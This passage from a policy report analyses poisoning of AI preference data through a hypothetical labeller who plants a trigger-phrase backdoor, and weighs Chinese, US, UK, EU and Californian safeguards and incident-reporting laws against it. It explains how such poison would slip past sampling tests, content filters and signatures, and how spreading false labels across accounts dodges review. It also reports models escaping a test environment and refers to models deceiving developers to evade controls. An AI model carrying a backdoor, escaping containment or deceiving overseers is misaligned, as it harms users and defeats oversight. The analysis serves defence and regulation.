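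If the reviewer rejected all 500 records and the batch contained fewer than 10,000 safety records, the failures would exceed 5% and the supplier would have to discard the batch. With more safety records, the supplier could simply correct the ones that failed. The platform's logs would still link all 500 to one worker, but somebody would have to look for the pattern. The review could also fail if the reviewer was careless or working with the saboteur, or if a project manager changed the records after approval.

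The sampling tests would be much less useful. A random sample of 4,000 purchased records would contain about 20 altered ones. Even if the checker spotted all of them, 99.5% of the sample would pass, and the standard requires only 96%. The data would also pass the software check, which requires 98%. In practice, the tests would probably reveal even less, because the provider samples from all its training data, where web text would far outnumber a few hundred preference records.

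Filters that look for harmful words have a different weakness, because unpoisoned safety preference data also contains harmful answers, labeled as rejected. In an example from the annotation standard, one answer is a refusal to help with pirated software and the other offers download links. Swapping their labels would leave the text unchanged, so a filter that ignored the labels would give the same result.

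The finished model would also pass the refusal test, since it would refuse harmful requests that don't contain the trigger phrase. The required backdoor check might find the backdoor, but only if the provider happened to choose a method that could detect it.

The Chinese standards are more useful once someone has discovered the trigger. Investigators could search the records for the phrase, then use the platform's logs to find out who wrote the records containing it. The EU's documentation rules do not require this level of detail. However, the Chinese training data standard also requires providers to promptly delete intermediate data from the filtering process, which could remove evidence of what the records looked like earlier.

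Subtler sabotage would face fewer obstacles. Someone who made a model favour a particular carmaker or prefer longer answers would be using lawful text and probably functional data, whose labels need only a spot check of unspecified size.

### Content screening as a security measure

Critics object to the purpose of the screening. CSET also translated a draft of the training data standard, as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. In a note, CSET explains that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light, as well as preventing physical harm and disinformation. In its translation of the services standard, CSET adds that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. A provider could therefore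 work hard to remove forbidden opinions without learning whether anyone had tampered with its data.

A broad definition of poisoning also creates a political risk. The People's Daily commentary warns that answers containing distorted facts could mislead the public and even endanger national security. If officials decide which facts are distorted, they could treat accurate but unwelcome information as poison. The published cases do not show officials doing this under the heading of data poisoning, but a broad definition would make it easier.

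Defenders of screening can argue that it makes attacks harder even if it was designed for another purpose. People's Daily argues for stricter screening and review on the grounds that they would leave less room for malicious data. The argument is fairly strong for the hypothetical case, because an attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests will usually have to mark harmful answers as good, which a reviewer checking for harmful content can notice. It is much weaker for attacks that use only harmless-looking text.

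The most useful protections in the annotation standard, separate reviewers and detailed logs, would work equally well with a different definition of harmful content, so another country could adopt them without China's list of forbidden topics.

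## Security guidance and provenance standards

Security agencies in the US, the UK and allied countries discuss poisoned alignment data more explicitly than most of the laws that apply to it. But their guidance is voluntary, and its main technical defence, the digital signature, reveals only changes made after signing. Companies and researchers have designed formats for documenting datasets, and California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. These documents can help to trace a poisoned dataset, but most describe the dataset as a whole and do not show who wrote each entry.

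### What the US and allied agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* jointly with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance explicitly covers post-training and recommends digital signatures for the data used in fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

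Under this advice, whoever creates a dataset signs the original version, and anyone who later changes it signs the new version. The developer keeps the data in an append-only database, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. The developer checks the database's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, should abandon the run and audit the whole database. These measures are meant to stop any one person from changing the data without leaving a trace.

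NSA advises developers that buy data to check it for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to digitally sign it when it arrives. It also suggests that they require the supplier to certify that the data is free from "known compromised data". In the hypothetical case, the contractor could honestly certify this, because it did not know what its worker had done. A certificate that described the supplier's checks would be more informative. NSA comes close to recommending this when it calls on data curators to attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence such as test results.

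The most detailed advice is about web data. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired web domain that a public dataset links to and replaces the content. According to the NSA, this can cost as little as $60 for some datasets. If the curator recorded a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the original content, comparing hashes exposes the change. This check works because the attacker changes the content after the curator has listed it. It would not catch a dishonest labeller, who acts while workers are still producing the data.

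Some of the other advice does not fit the experimental evidence. NSA recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are few of them. But extra clean data did little to weaken the attack in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, and it strengthened the backdoor in some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The guidance also suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to be an attack, and a gradual change ordinary data drift. But a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses the trigger.

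The agencies acknowledge that filtering out malicious data is a "best-effort endeavor" and that it is not yet practical to prescribe precise methods.

### How NIST classifies poisoning

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes many of the technical standards that US agencies and companies use. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) sorts them by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker can control. For generative models, it places data poisoning under supply chain attacks, alongside models that a third party has sabotaged. It lists fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback as possible targets, because developers may collect that data from many people.

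NIST's taxonomy fits the hypothetical case well. The worker controls part of the training data and uses it to plant a backdoor. The goal is what NIST calls "misuse enablement", defeating the restrictions a developer has placed on its model. If the worker had instead made the model recommend a particular carmaker, the goal would be an "integrity violation". NIST counts both as poisoning regardless of how serious the consequences are, whereas the EU's Code of Practice covers only poisoning that could create a systemic risk.

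The taxonomy is mainly a classification, and its section on countermeasures is short. It recommends checking hashes and filtering the data, but warns that finding poison in a large body of training data "may be very difficult". It also recommends designing applications on the assumption that the model is untrusted. The recruitment company could do this by giving recruiters a fixed list of criteria. NIST describes the report as voluntary guidance.

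NIST's 2024 profile for developing generative AI securely, SP 800-218A, recommends that developers check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for fine-tuning or alignment. It also recommends that they track where the data came from and list any data whose origin they don't know. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of another profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both profiles are voluntary.

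### The UK code and the European standard based on it

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Since the code is voluntary, even its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it or promise someone that they will.

The code mentions alignment data only in a recommendation that developers document the sources of their training data, "including fine-tuning data and human or other operational feedback". The firmer provision on poisoning requires developers to record how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they use it. The UK government reasons that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, if at all. The record should include details such as the web address and the time of collection, so that a developer can check whether a reported attack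 affected its data. The same reasoning applies to purchased preference records, but this provision does not cover them.

More general requirements partly fill the gap. Developers must keep an audit trail of how they manage datasets, maintain an inventory of their assets, use version control, and check and clean their data. They must repeat the data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. They must also investigate outside providers before working with them, and should make sure these providers follow the code. A data supplier may also have duties as a "data custodian", the code's term for anyone who controls the integrity of data used in an AI system. A developer that met all these requirements would know which supplier delivered the poisoned file, but not necessarily which worker wrote the 500 altered records.

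The code's requirement that developers securely delete "applicable data" when they decommission a model could hinder an investigation. Deletion is sensible for old data that might leak, but a developer that withdrew the poisoned model and deleted the preference records would destroy the evidence. The code does not define which data is applicable, so a careful developer could justify keeping the records.

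The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted in December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), repeats the code's provisions almost word for word, so it also has a firm rule for public data and only a recommendation for fine-tuning data. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. A companion document covers how to assess compliance.

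EN 304 223 does not become law when a country adopts it as a national standard. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A provider that follows the standard therefore cannot expect the legal presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act that a harmonised standard would give.

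### How the guidance can become binding

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guidance. A contract is the simplest way to make such advice binding. A developer can require its data supplier to sign every delivery, follow EN 304 223 and describe its checks in writing. If the supplier breaks these terms, the developer can claim for breach of contract, even though no law required the signatures. The terms are more useful if the developer can also audit the supplier. A large developer can probably negotiate these terms, but a small company that buys a ready-made dataset may have to accept the seller's.

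Governments can set similar conditions when they buy AI. EU procurement law lets public buyers specify the national version of a European standard, as long as they accept equivalent solutions. A ministry could therefore ask for a chatbot that meets EN 304 223. However, the developer could satisfy the standard's recommendation on fine-tuning data with a fairly general description.

US federal agencies must apply security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue, to their own systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting these controls to AI, with one set specifically for AI developers. An agency that adopted them could require its contractors to apply them too. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys that addresses supply chain risks, including data poisoning.

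The White House has weakened another possible route. From 2022, it required agencies to collect statements from software suppliers that they followed NIST's secure development practices, although the statements did not cover the AI profile. In January 2026, it withdrew the general requirement and left the decision to each agency. None of these purchasing rules would affect a developer that sells only to consumers. If a developer also sells to the government, they would affect its consumer products only if it used the same data and procedures for both.

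### Documentation formats and dataset inventories

*Datasheets for Datasets*, first released by Gebru and colleagues in 2018, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, who collected the data and how those people were paid, what errors it contains, and whether the raw version was kept. A datasheet for the 100,000 preference pairs might show that contractors labelled them and that a second person reviewed only a small share. A person can learn a lot from the answers, but software can't easily check them because they are written in ordinary prose.

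Newer formats are easier for software to read. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards in 2024 with fields for a dataset's source, how and when it was produced, and its permitted uses. The MLCommons consortium released Croissant that year. Croissant describes a dataset's files and structure so that training software can load them, and it can include a hash of each file. An optional extension has fields for labelling details, such as the platform used and the number of labels per item.

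Developers can also list datasets in a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. Companies use these inventories to check whether they depend on a component with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for models and datasets.

Inventories are most useful after someone has found the poison. Suppose the contractor sold the same file of 100,000 records to three developers. If each developer's inventory included the file's hash, all three could quickly check whether they had used it and in which models. But any change to a file changes its hash, so each inventory would have to list the file as delivered, not only the merged and filtered dataset the developer made from it.

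All these formats normally describe a whole dataset or file, so a supplier could complete every field accurately for one with 500 sabotaged labels.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 is binding, but its purpose is transparency, not security. Civil Code section 3111 has required developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites since 1 January 2026. They must do so before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The duty covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022.

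The documentation has to cover 12 topics, none of which is about tampering. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their purpose and size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law covers fine-tuning data because its definition of training includes "testing, validating, or fine tuning", according to the National Law Review. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also publish a summary if this materially changes how the system works or performs. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the law has no computing threshold. A company that adapted an existing model with the 100,000 preference pairs would therefore probably have to disclose them in California, though not under the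 EU's rules for general-purpose models.

It is less clear what the company would have to disclose. The law firm ECJ explains that legislators replaced an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" with a less burdensome "high-level summary". The firm questions whether a developer could comply by listing its sources without showing which one supplied each dataset. If so, the company could name its contractor in a long list without revealing that the contractor supplied the preference data. OpenAI's disclosure groups its sources into broad categories, such as partnerships, users and human trainers.

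AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI names California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement and reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. In January, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) described the law as modest on its face and not yet enforced.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. The district court refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the court found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of these claims. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision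 by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

The two sides disagree about how strictly the courts should examine the law. xAI says California must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, to which courts apply a less demanding test. The Knight Institute supports the state in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief, arguing that the law informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

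xAI's point about rivals has some force for alignment data, since leading developers regard their preference data as a competitive advantage. But even a thorough public summary would not show that 500 records out of 100,000 were false.

### Signing a preference file, step by step

Suppose the contractor in the hypothetical case follows the joint guidance and signs its file of 100,000 preference pairs before delivery.

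1. The contractor runs the finished file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. Even a tiny change gives a completely different code. For example, the code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end of the sentence it begins with ef537f25.

2. The contractor signs the code using a private key, a secret number that only the contractor holds.

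3. The contractor sends the file and the signature to the developer. The developer obtains the matching public key separately, ideally with a certificate from a trusted authority that confirms whose key it is.

4. The developer hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against the result.

5. The developer repeats the check immediately before training. If an engineer has changed the file in the meantime, for example to remove duplicates, the engineer must have signed the new version.

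In symbols:

h = SHA-256(file)

s = Sign(private key, h)

accept the file only if Verify(public key, SHA-256(received file), s) is true

The hash needs to be signed because an attacker who can replace the file could also replace a hash stored beside it. The attacker can't produce a valid signature for the new hash without the private key. The table shows how the check would work against different people.

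| Who changes the data | Result of the check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider flips 500 labels during delivery | Fails | The received file has a different hash |
| An engineer edits the stored file and does not sign it | Fails | The old signature does not match the new hash |
| An engineer edits the file and signs the new version | Passes | The signature is valid, but it identifies the engineer |
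| A project manager at the contractor rewrites labels before signing | Passes | The contractor signs the altered file |
| A labeller enters 500 false labels | Passes | The false labels are part of the original file |

In the last case, the system works as its designers intended. The contractor hashes a file that already contains the false labels, the developer computes the same hash, and the signature correctly confirms that the contractor delivered this file. NSA similarly recognises that content credentials, which are signed records of where a piece of media came from and who edited it, do not by themselves show whether the content is true.

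The signature would still be useful in a later dispute, because the contractor could not easily deny having delivered the poisoned records. Signing earlier would provide more protection. If the labelling platform signed each judgement as the worker entered it, the project manager could no longer rewrite labels unnoticed. The platform could also hash each record separately, which would show which ones had changed. A set of 100,000 hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up only 3.2 megabytes.

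### Recording who wrote each label

A developer can trace a dishonest labeller only if a record links each label to the person who entered it. For every preference pair, the record would identify who wrote the prompt and who chose the better answer, and give the time and the version of the labelling instructions. It would also keep the original label and show who made each later change. If a model chose the label, the record would identify the model and include its instructions.

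Once investigators had traced the 500 altered records to one worker, they could examine the rest of that worker's output, including work for other customers.

The provenance record could help even if nobody knew the trigger. The sabotage barely changes the error rate of the whole dataset, but it would change the worker's own error rate much more. If the worker supplied 10,000 of the records and honest labellers get 5% wrong, the sabotage would raise the worker's rate from 5% to almost 10%. If reviewers checked 200 random records from each worker, they would expect about 10 errors from an honest worker and about 20 from the saboteur. An honest worker would make 20 or more errors by chance less than 1% of the time.

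This method only works if reviewers can recognise a wrong label. They can when a label marks a harmful answer as better than a refusal, but probably not when both answers are acceptable. A saboteur could also spread the 500 false labels evenly over ten accounts with 10,000 records each, which would raise each account's error rate by only about half a percentage point.

The main objection is privacy. Preference judgements can reveal a labeller's views on politics, religion or sex, and a supplier could use the recorded times to monitor how fast people work. Replacing names with pseudonyms reduces the risk, but under EU data protection law the records are still personal data for a company that can match the pseudonyms to people. The supplier could keep the names and reveal one only during an investigation. That would protect workers from the developer but would also let a dishonest supplier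 obstruct the investigation, so it might be better for an independent body to hold the names.

A permanent log can also conflict with duties to delete personal data. The NSA accepts that developers may need to delete older material from an append-only database. Developers could put only pseudonyms in the log and keep the names in a separate file, so that deleting a name would leave the history of changes intact. User ratings are harder to handle, because linking each rating to an account could help expose a coordinated attack but would also link people to their private chats.

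At 500 bytes per record, the log for 100,000 preference pairs would take up only 50 megabytes. Most of the effort would go into connecting different suppliers' platforms and keeping the identifiers attached whenever someone merges or filters the data. The reviews would also take time, since checking 200 records from each of ten workers means reviewing 2,000 records, or 2% of the dataset. Commercial suppliers can probably manage this, because China's annotation standard already calls for platforms to log who did what.

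For public datasets and older purchased ones, a developer may be unable to find out who wrote each record. The developer can at least follow NIST's advice to list data of unknown origin, and then avoid using that data to teach the model when to refuse.

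## Reporting a poisoned dataset to the authorities

A developer that discovers the 500 altered records usually has no clear duty to tell a regulator until someone has been harmed. AI reporting laws in the EU and the US mostly cover deaths, injuries and other serious damage, but a backdoor can go unused for months. The main exceptions are an EU duty, not yet in effect, to disclose when a high-risk system poses a risk, and an EU law on the security of digital products, which may or may not cover poisoned data.

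The developer's duties depend mainly on when it finds the poisoned records. It might find and delete them on delivery. It might learn of the trigger phrase from a researcher after releasing the model, with no sign that anyone has used the phrase. Or it might find out only after someone has used the phrase and caused harm. The table gives the developer's likely position in each case.

| Law | Found before training | Found after release, no known harm | Found after harm |
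|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (recruitment tools from December 2027) | No report | Report if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days, if the harm is serious |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | No report | Probably no incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report | Report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, if the harm is serious |
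| EU Cyber Resilience Act, digital products | No report | Arguably a first warning within 24 hours | First warning within 24 hours if an attacker exploited the backdoor |
| California's SB 53, most powerful models | No report | No report | Report within 15 days, but only for physical injury or catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No report | No report | Report within 72 hours, on nearly the same definition as California |

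### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
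- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission interprets "malfunction" broadly in its draft guidance. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. A model that stops refusing harmful requests when a prompt contains a certain phrase has malfunctioned in this sense. But a malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed results, so a backdoor that nobody has used does not qualify.

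The harm does not have to be physical. Suppose a recruiter happens to use the trigger phrase and the recruitment tool leaves women off the shortlist. The employer has probably broken equality law, and the tool's answer led to the breach at least indirectly, even if a person made the final decision.

### When the recruitment company must report

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. In the hypothetical case, the provider is the company selling the recruitment tool, not the model's developer. The company has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It must report sooner if it has already established that its system was the likely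 cause. The first report can be incomplete (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

The company must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for poisoned data because the obvious response, swapping in a clean model, could destroy the evidence. But the company may never learn that poisoned data was the cause, because it cannot search the preference records.

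Article 20 of the Act partly covers the period before anyone is harmed. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. A hidden phrase that makes a recruitment tool discriminate presents such a risk even if no recruiter has typed it. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to report an unused backdoor, but it does not apply to a general chatbot.

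It is less clear when Article 73 starts applying. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026, and the article is in a different chapter from the requirements that the EU postponed in July. But the rules on high-risk recruitment tools don't apply until 2 December 2027, so until then a provider can plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same date for the related duty of some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

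The guidance is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) was open for comments until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that the final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026. There is little sign that the Commission has published it.

### When the model's developer must report

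Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports for the companies that signed its safety chapter.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
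| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer would have 10 days if someone used the backdoor to get instructions for a poison and a victim died, and five days if someone used it to write malware and broke into a company's network.

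The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The root cause analysis can wait for these later reports. This is reasonable, since tracing a harmful answer back to 500 preference records could take weeks, but other companies could keep training on the same supplier's data in the meantime. The required items don't include the supplier's identity. A developer that already knew about the poisoning would have to include it in the chain of events, but wouldn't necessarily have to name the supplier.

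The Commission has published a template for reporting these incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives developers one less reason to stay silent, although they may still worry about how a court would interpret the report.

The duty is harder to interpret before a model's release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that nothing it discovers during training is reportable. But the European Commission counts everything from the start of the large pre-training run as part of a model's life, and its page for Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". These passages support a duty to report serious harm during development.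 They do not support a duty to report if the developer finds the 500 records on delivery and deletes them, because the records have caused no harm.

Recent cases show that the threshold for reporting is uncertain. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all, and adds that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another incident, known as RubyGems, for which OpenAI filed no formal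 report. If it is this unclear whether developers must report actual break-ins, they have little reason to think they must report a backdoor that nobody has used.

### Whether tampering is a "serious cybersecurity breach"

A developer might have to report the poisoning itself if it counts as a cybersecurity breach. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat such breaches as serious incidents, although the Act's definition does not mention them. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

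The Code's wording fits data poisoning badly because it covers breaches that the involvement of the developer's model led to, such as a cyberattack carried out with the model's help. With poisoned data, the tampering comes first and changes the model. If nobody has used the trigger, the model has not led to any breach.

The Commission's guidelines are broader and cover serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks. If an outsider hacked the developer's servers and flipped 500 labels, the attack would plausibly be a breach related to the model, even though the model's behavior didn't cause it. The case is weaker for the contractor's worker, who entered the false labels through a normal account on another company's platform. A provider could argue that this was fraud or bad work, not a breach of its security.

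The guidelines do not define "serious" either. A regulator could judge seriousness by what the tampering made possible, such as help with weapons, or by how much damage had followed. The first approach would cover some backdoors before anyone used them, but under the second the developer would not have to report until harm had occurred. The two documents are consistent if the Code's five-day deadline applies only to breaches the model caused and other serious breaches fall under the general duty to report without undue delay. But a signatory that followed the Code's text and did not report would have a good defence.

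### What the Code does with near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A backdoor that unlocks instructions for a nerve agent fits this description well if it is found before anyone uses it. The Code has no separate report for near misses, but the AI Office could learn about one in two ways.

If a serious incident happens later, the developer must include in its report any patterns it has found that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. This information helps investigators, but only after the harm has occurred.

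A near miss can also require the developer to update its Model Report, where it explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds, and the Code lists near misses among the examples. It must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and normally give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. The nerve agent backdoor should trigger an update because the developer had assumed its model would refuse such requests, but a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular carmaker probably should not.

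This is a slower and less certain way to warn the authorities than serious incident reporting, which has deadlines. A developer could spend weeks deciding whether its explanation was still valid. It could also retrain the model and report the change mainly as a safety improvement, though a full update would still have to explain why the retraining was necessary.

### California, New York and Illinois

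According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires US companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test environment, so current duties come mostly from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Mayer Brown (2025) lists three kinds of "critical safety incident":

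- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

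The more natural reading is that poisoning training data is not an unauthorised modification of the model's weights, because the developer chose to run the training and the labeller never had access to the weights. Security specialists also normally treat changing the data and changing the weights as different attacks. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) puts modification alongside access and theft, which suggests that its drafters had intruders in mind. One could still call the poisoning an unauthorised modification, because training on the poisoned data does change the weights and the developer never agreed to the change the attacker wanted.

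The argument matters only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", so legislators considered a wider duty and rejected it. The rule on deception has no such condition, but it does not fit well either, because with a backdoor the labeller deceives the developer, while the model behaves as it was trained to. The rule would better fit a model trained to hide its behaviour from monitors, if the risk were catastrophic.

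A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident, so it is not a general duty to warn about danger. The discriminatory recruitment tool would be reportable under the EU's definition but not California's, because nobody was physically injured.

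The state may still learn of an unused backdoor indirectly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that every three months, developers must send the Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. A developer that found a dangerous backdoor in a model its staff used would have reason to mention it in those assessments.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both laws use essentially the same definitions as California's but set a 72-hour reporting deadline. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer therefore cannot wait until it has finished its investigation to report.

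New York's report is short. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, it contains the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to mention training data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, which allows the developer to explain what it does not know if an unrelated company modified the model. This would help if a customer had fine-tuned the model on the poisoned records.

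New York's financial regulator can write rules under the Act, so it could clarify whether sabotaging training data counts as modifying a model's weights. It probably could not remove the harm requirement, because it is in the Act itself. Fines under the Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Trump administration wants one federal law instead of separate state ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the RAISE Act is in tension with that plan, but at the end of November 2026 Fischer and Presta still described state rules as the main source of reporting duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three state laws already form essentially a national framework. If so, that framework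 generally does not require an incident report for an unused backdoor.

### Whether general cybersecurity laws fill the gap

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may come closer to covering the 500 records than the AI Act does. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices.

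An unused backdoor is not an actively exploited vulnerability, because that category requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw. But it could count as a severe incident. An incident can qualify if it could damage a product's ability to protect important data or functions, even if it hasn't yet. The preamble counts attacks on a manufacturer's development process as severe incidents if they increase the risk to users, such as when an attacker plants malicious code in the channel for software updates. Poisoning a model's alignment data is similar, since the attacker uses the manufacturer's process to deliver the flaw. If a regulator agreed, the manufacturer would have to send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

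The argument has two weak points. The Act protects the security of data and functions, and a model that gives a harmful answer has not necessarily compromised either. A poisoned agent that leaks a user's private details, like the ones Boisvert and colleagues trained, is a much clearer case. The Act also covers products such as a downloadable app more clearly than a chatbot used only through a website.

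NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, including one that could cause severe disruption or considerable damage. AI model development is not a listed sector, though some large developers also run cloud services. A hospital that discovered a backdoor in an assistant it used to prioritise patients might therefore have to report it even if the model's developer did not have to. NIS2 also defines near misses, which organisations may report but don't have to.

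### Whether a warning reaches the other buyers

Suppose the contractor sold the same 100,000 records to three developers and only one found the sabotage. The AI reporting laws do not require it to tell the other two. Any report it had to file would go to officials, who may be unable to pass on the details. California publishes only an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The Commission must protect confidential business information, and the AI Office has no routine list showing which developers bought from which supplier.

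The contractor can best warn everyone, because it knows its customers and can look up the worker's other projects. But it does not provide a model or a high-risk system, so the AI Act's incident duties do not apply to it. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply either, since a file of preference records is not software. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to tell that customer about a breach, but preference records may contain no personal data.

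The remaining option is the contract, in which a developer can require its supplier to report any suspected tampering within a few days, including tampering found in another customer's order. Without such a term, a supplier that keeps quiet may later have to pay compensation, but by then the other two developers could have released their models. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to tell third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. A contractor could use such a channel, but the Code doesn't require it to.

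The recruitment company has a somewhat better claim to a warning from the model's developer. Article 53 requires the developer to maintain up-to-date information for companies that build on the model, which should help them understand the model's limitations. A known backdoor is surely a limitation, but the article doesn't mention poisoning or set a deadline for warning existing customers.

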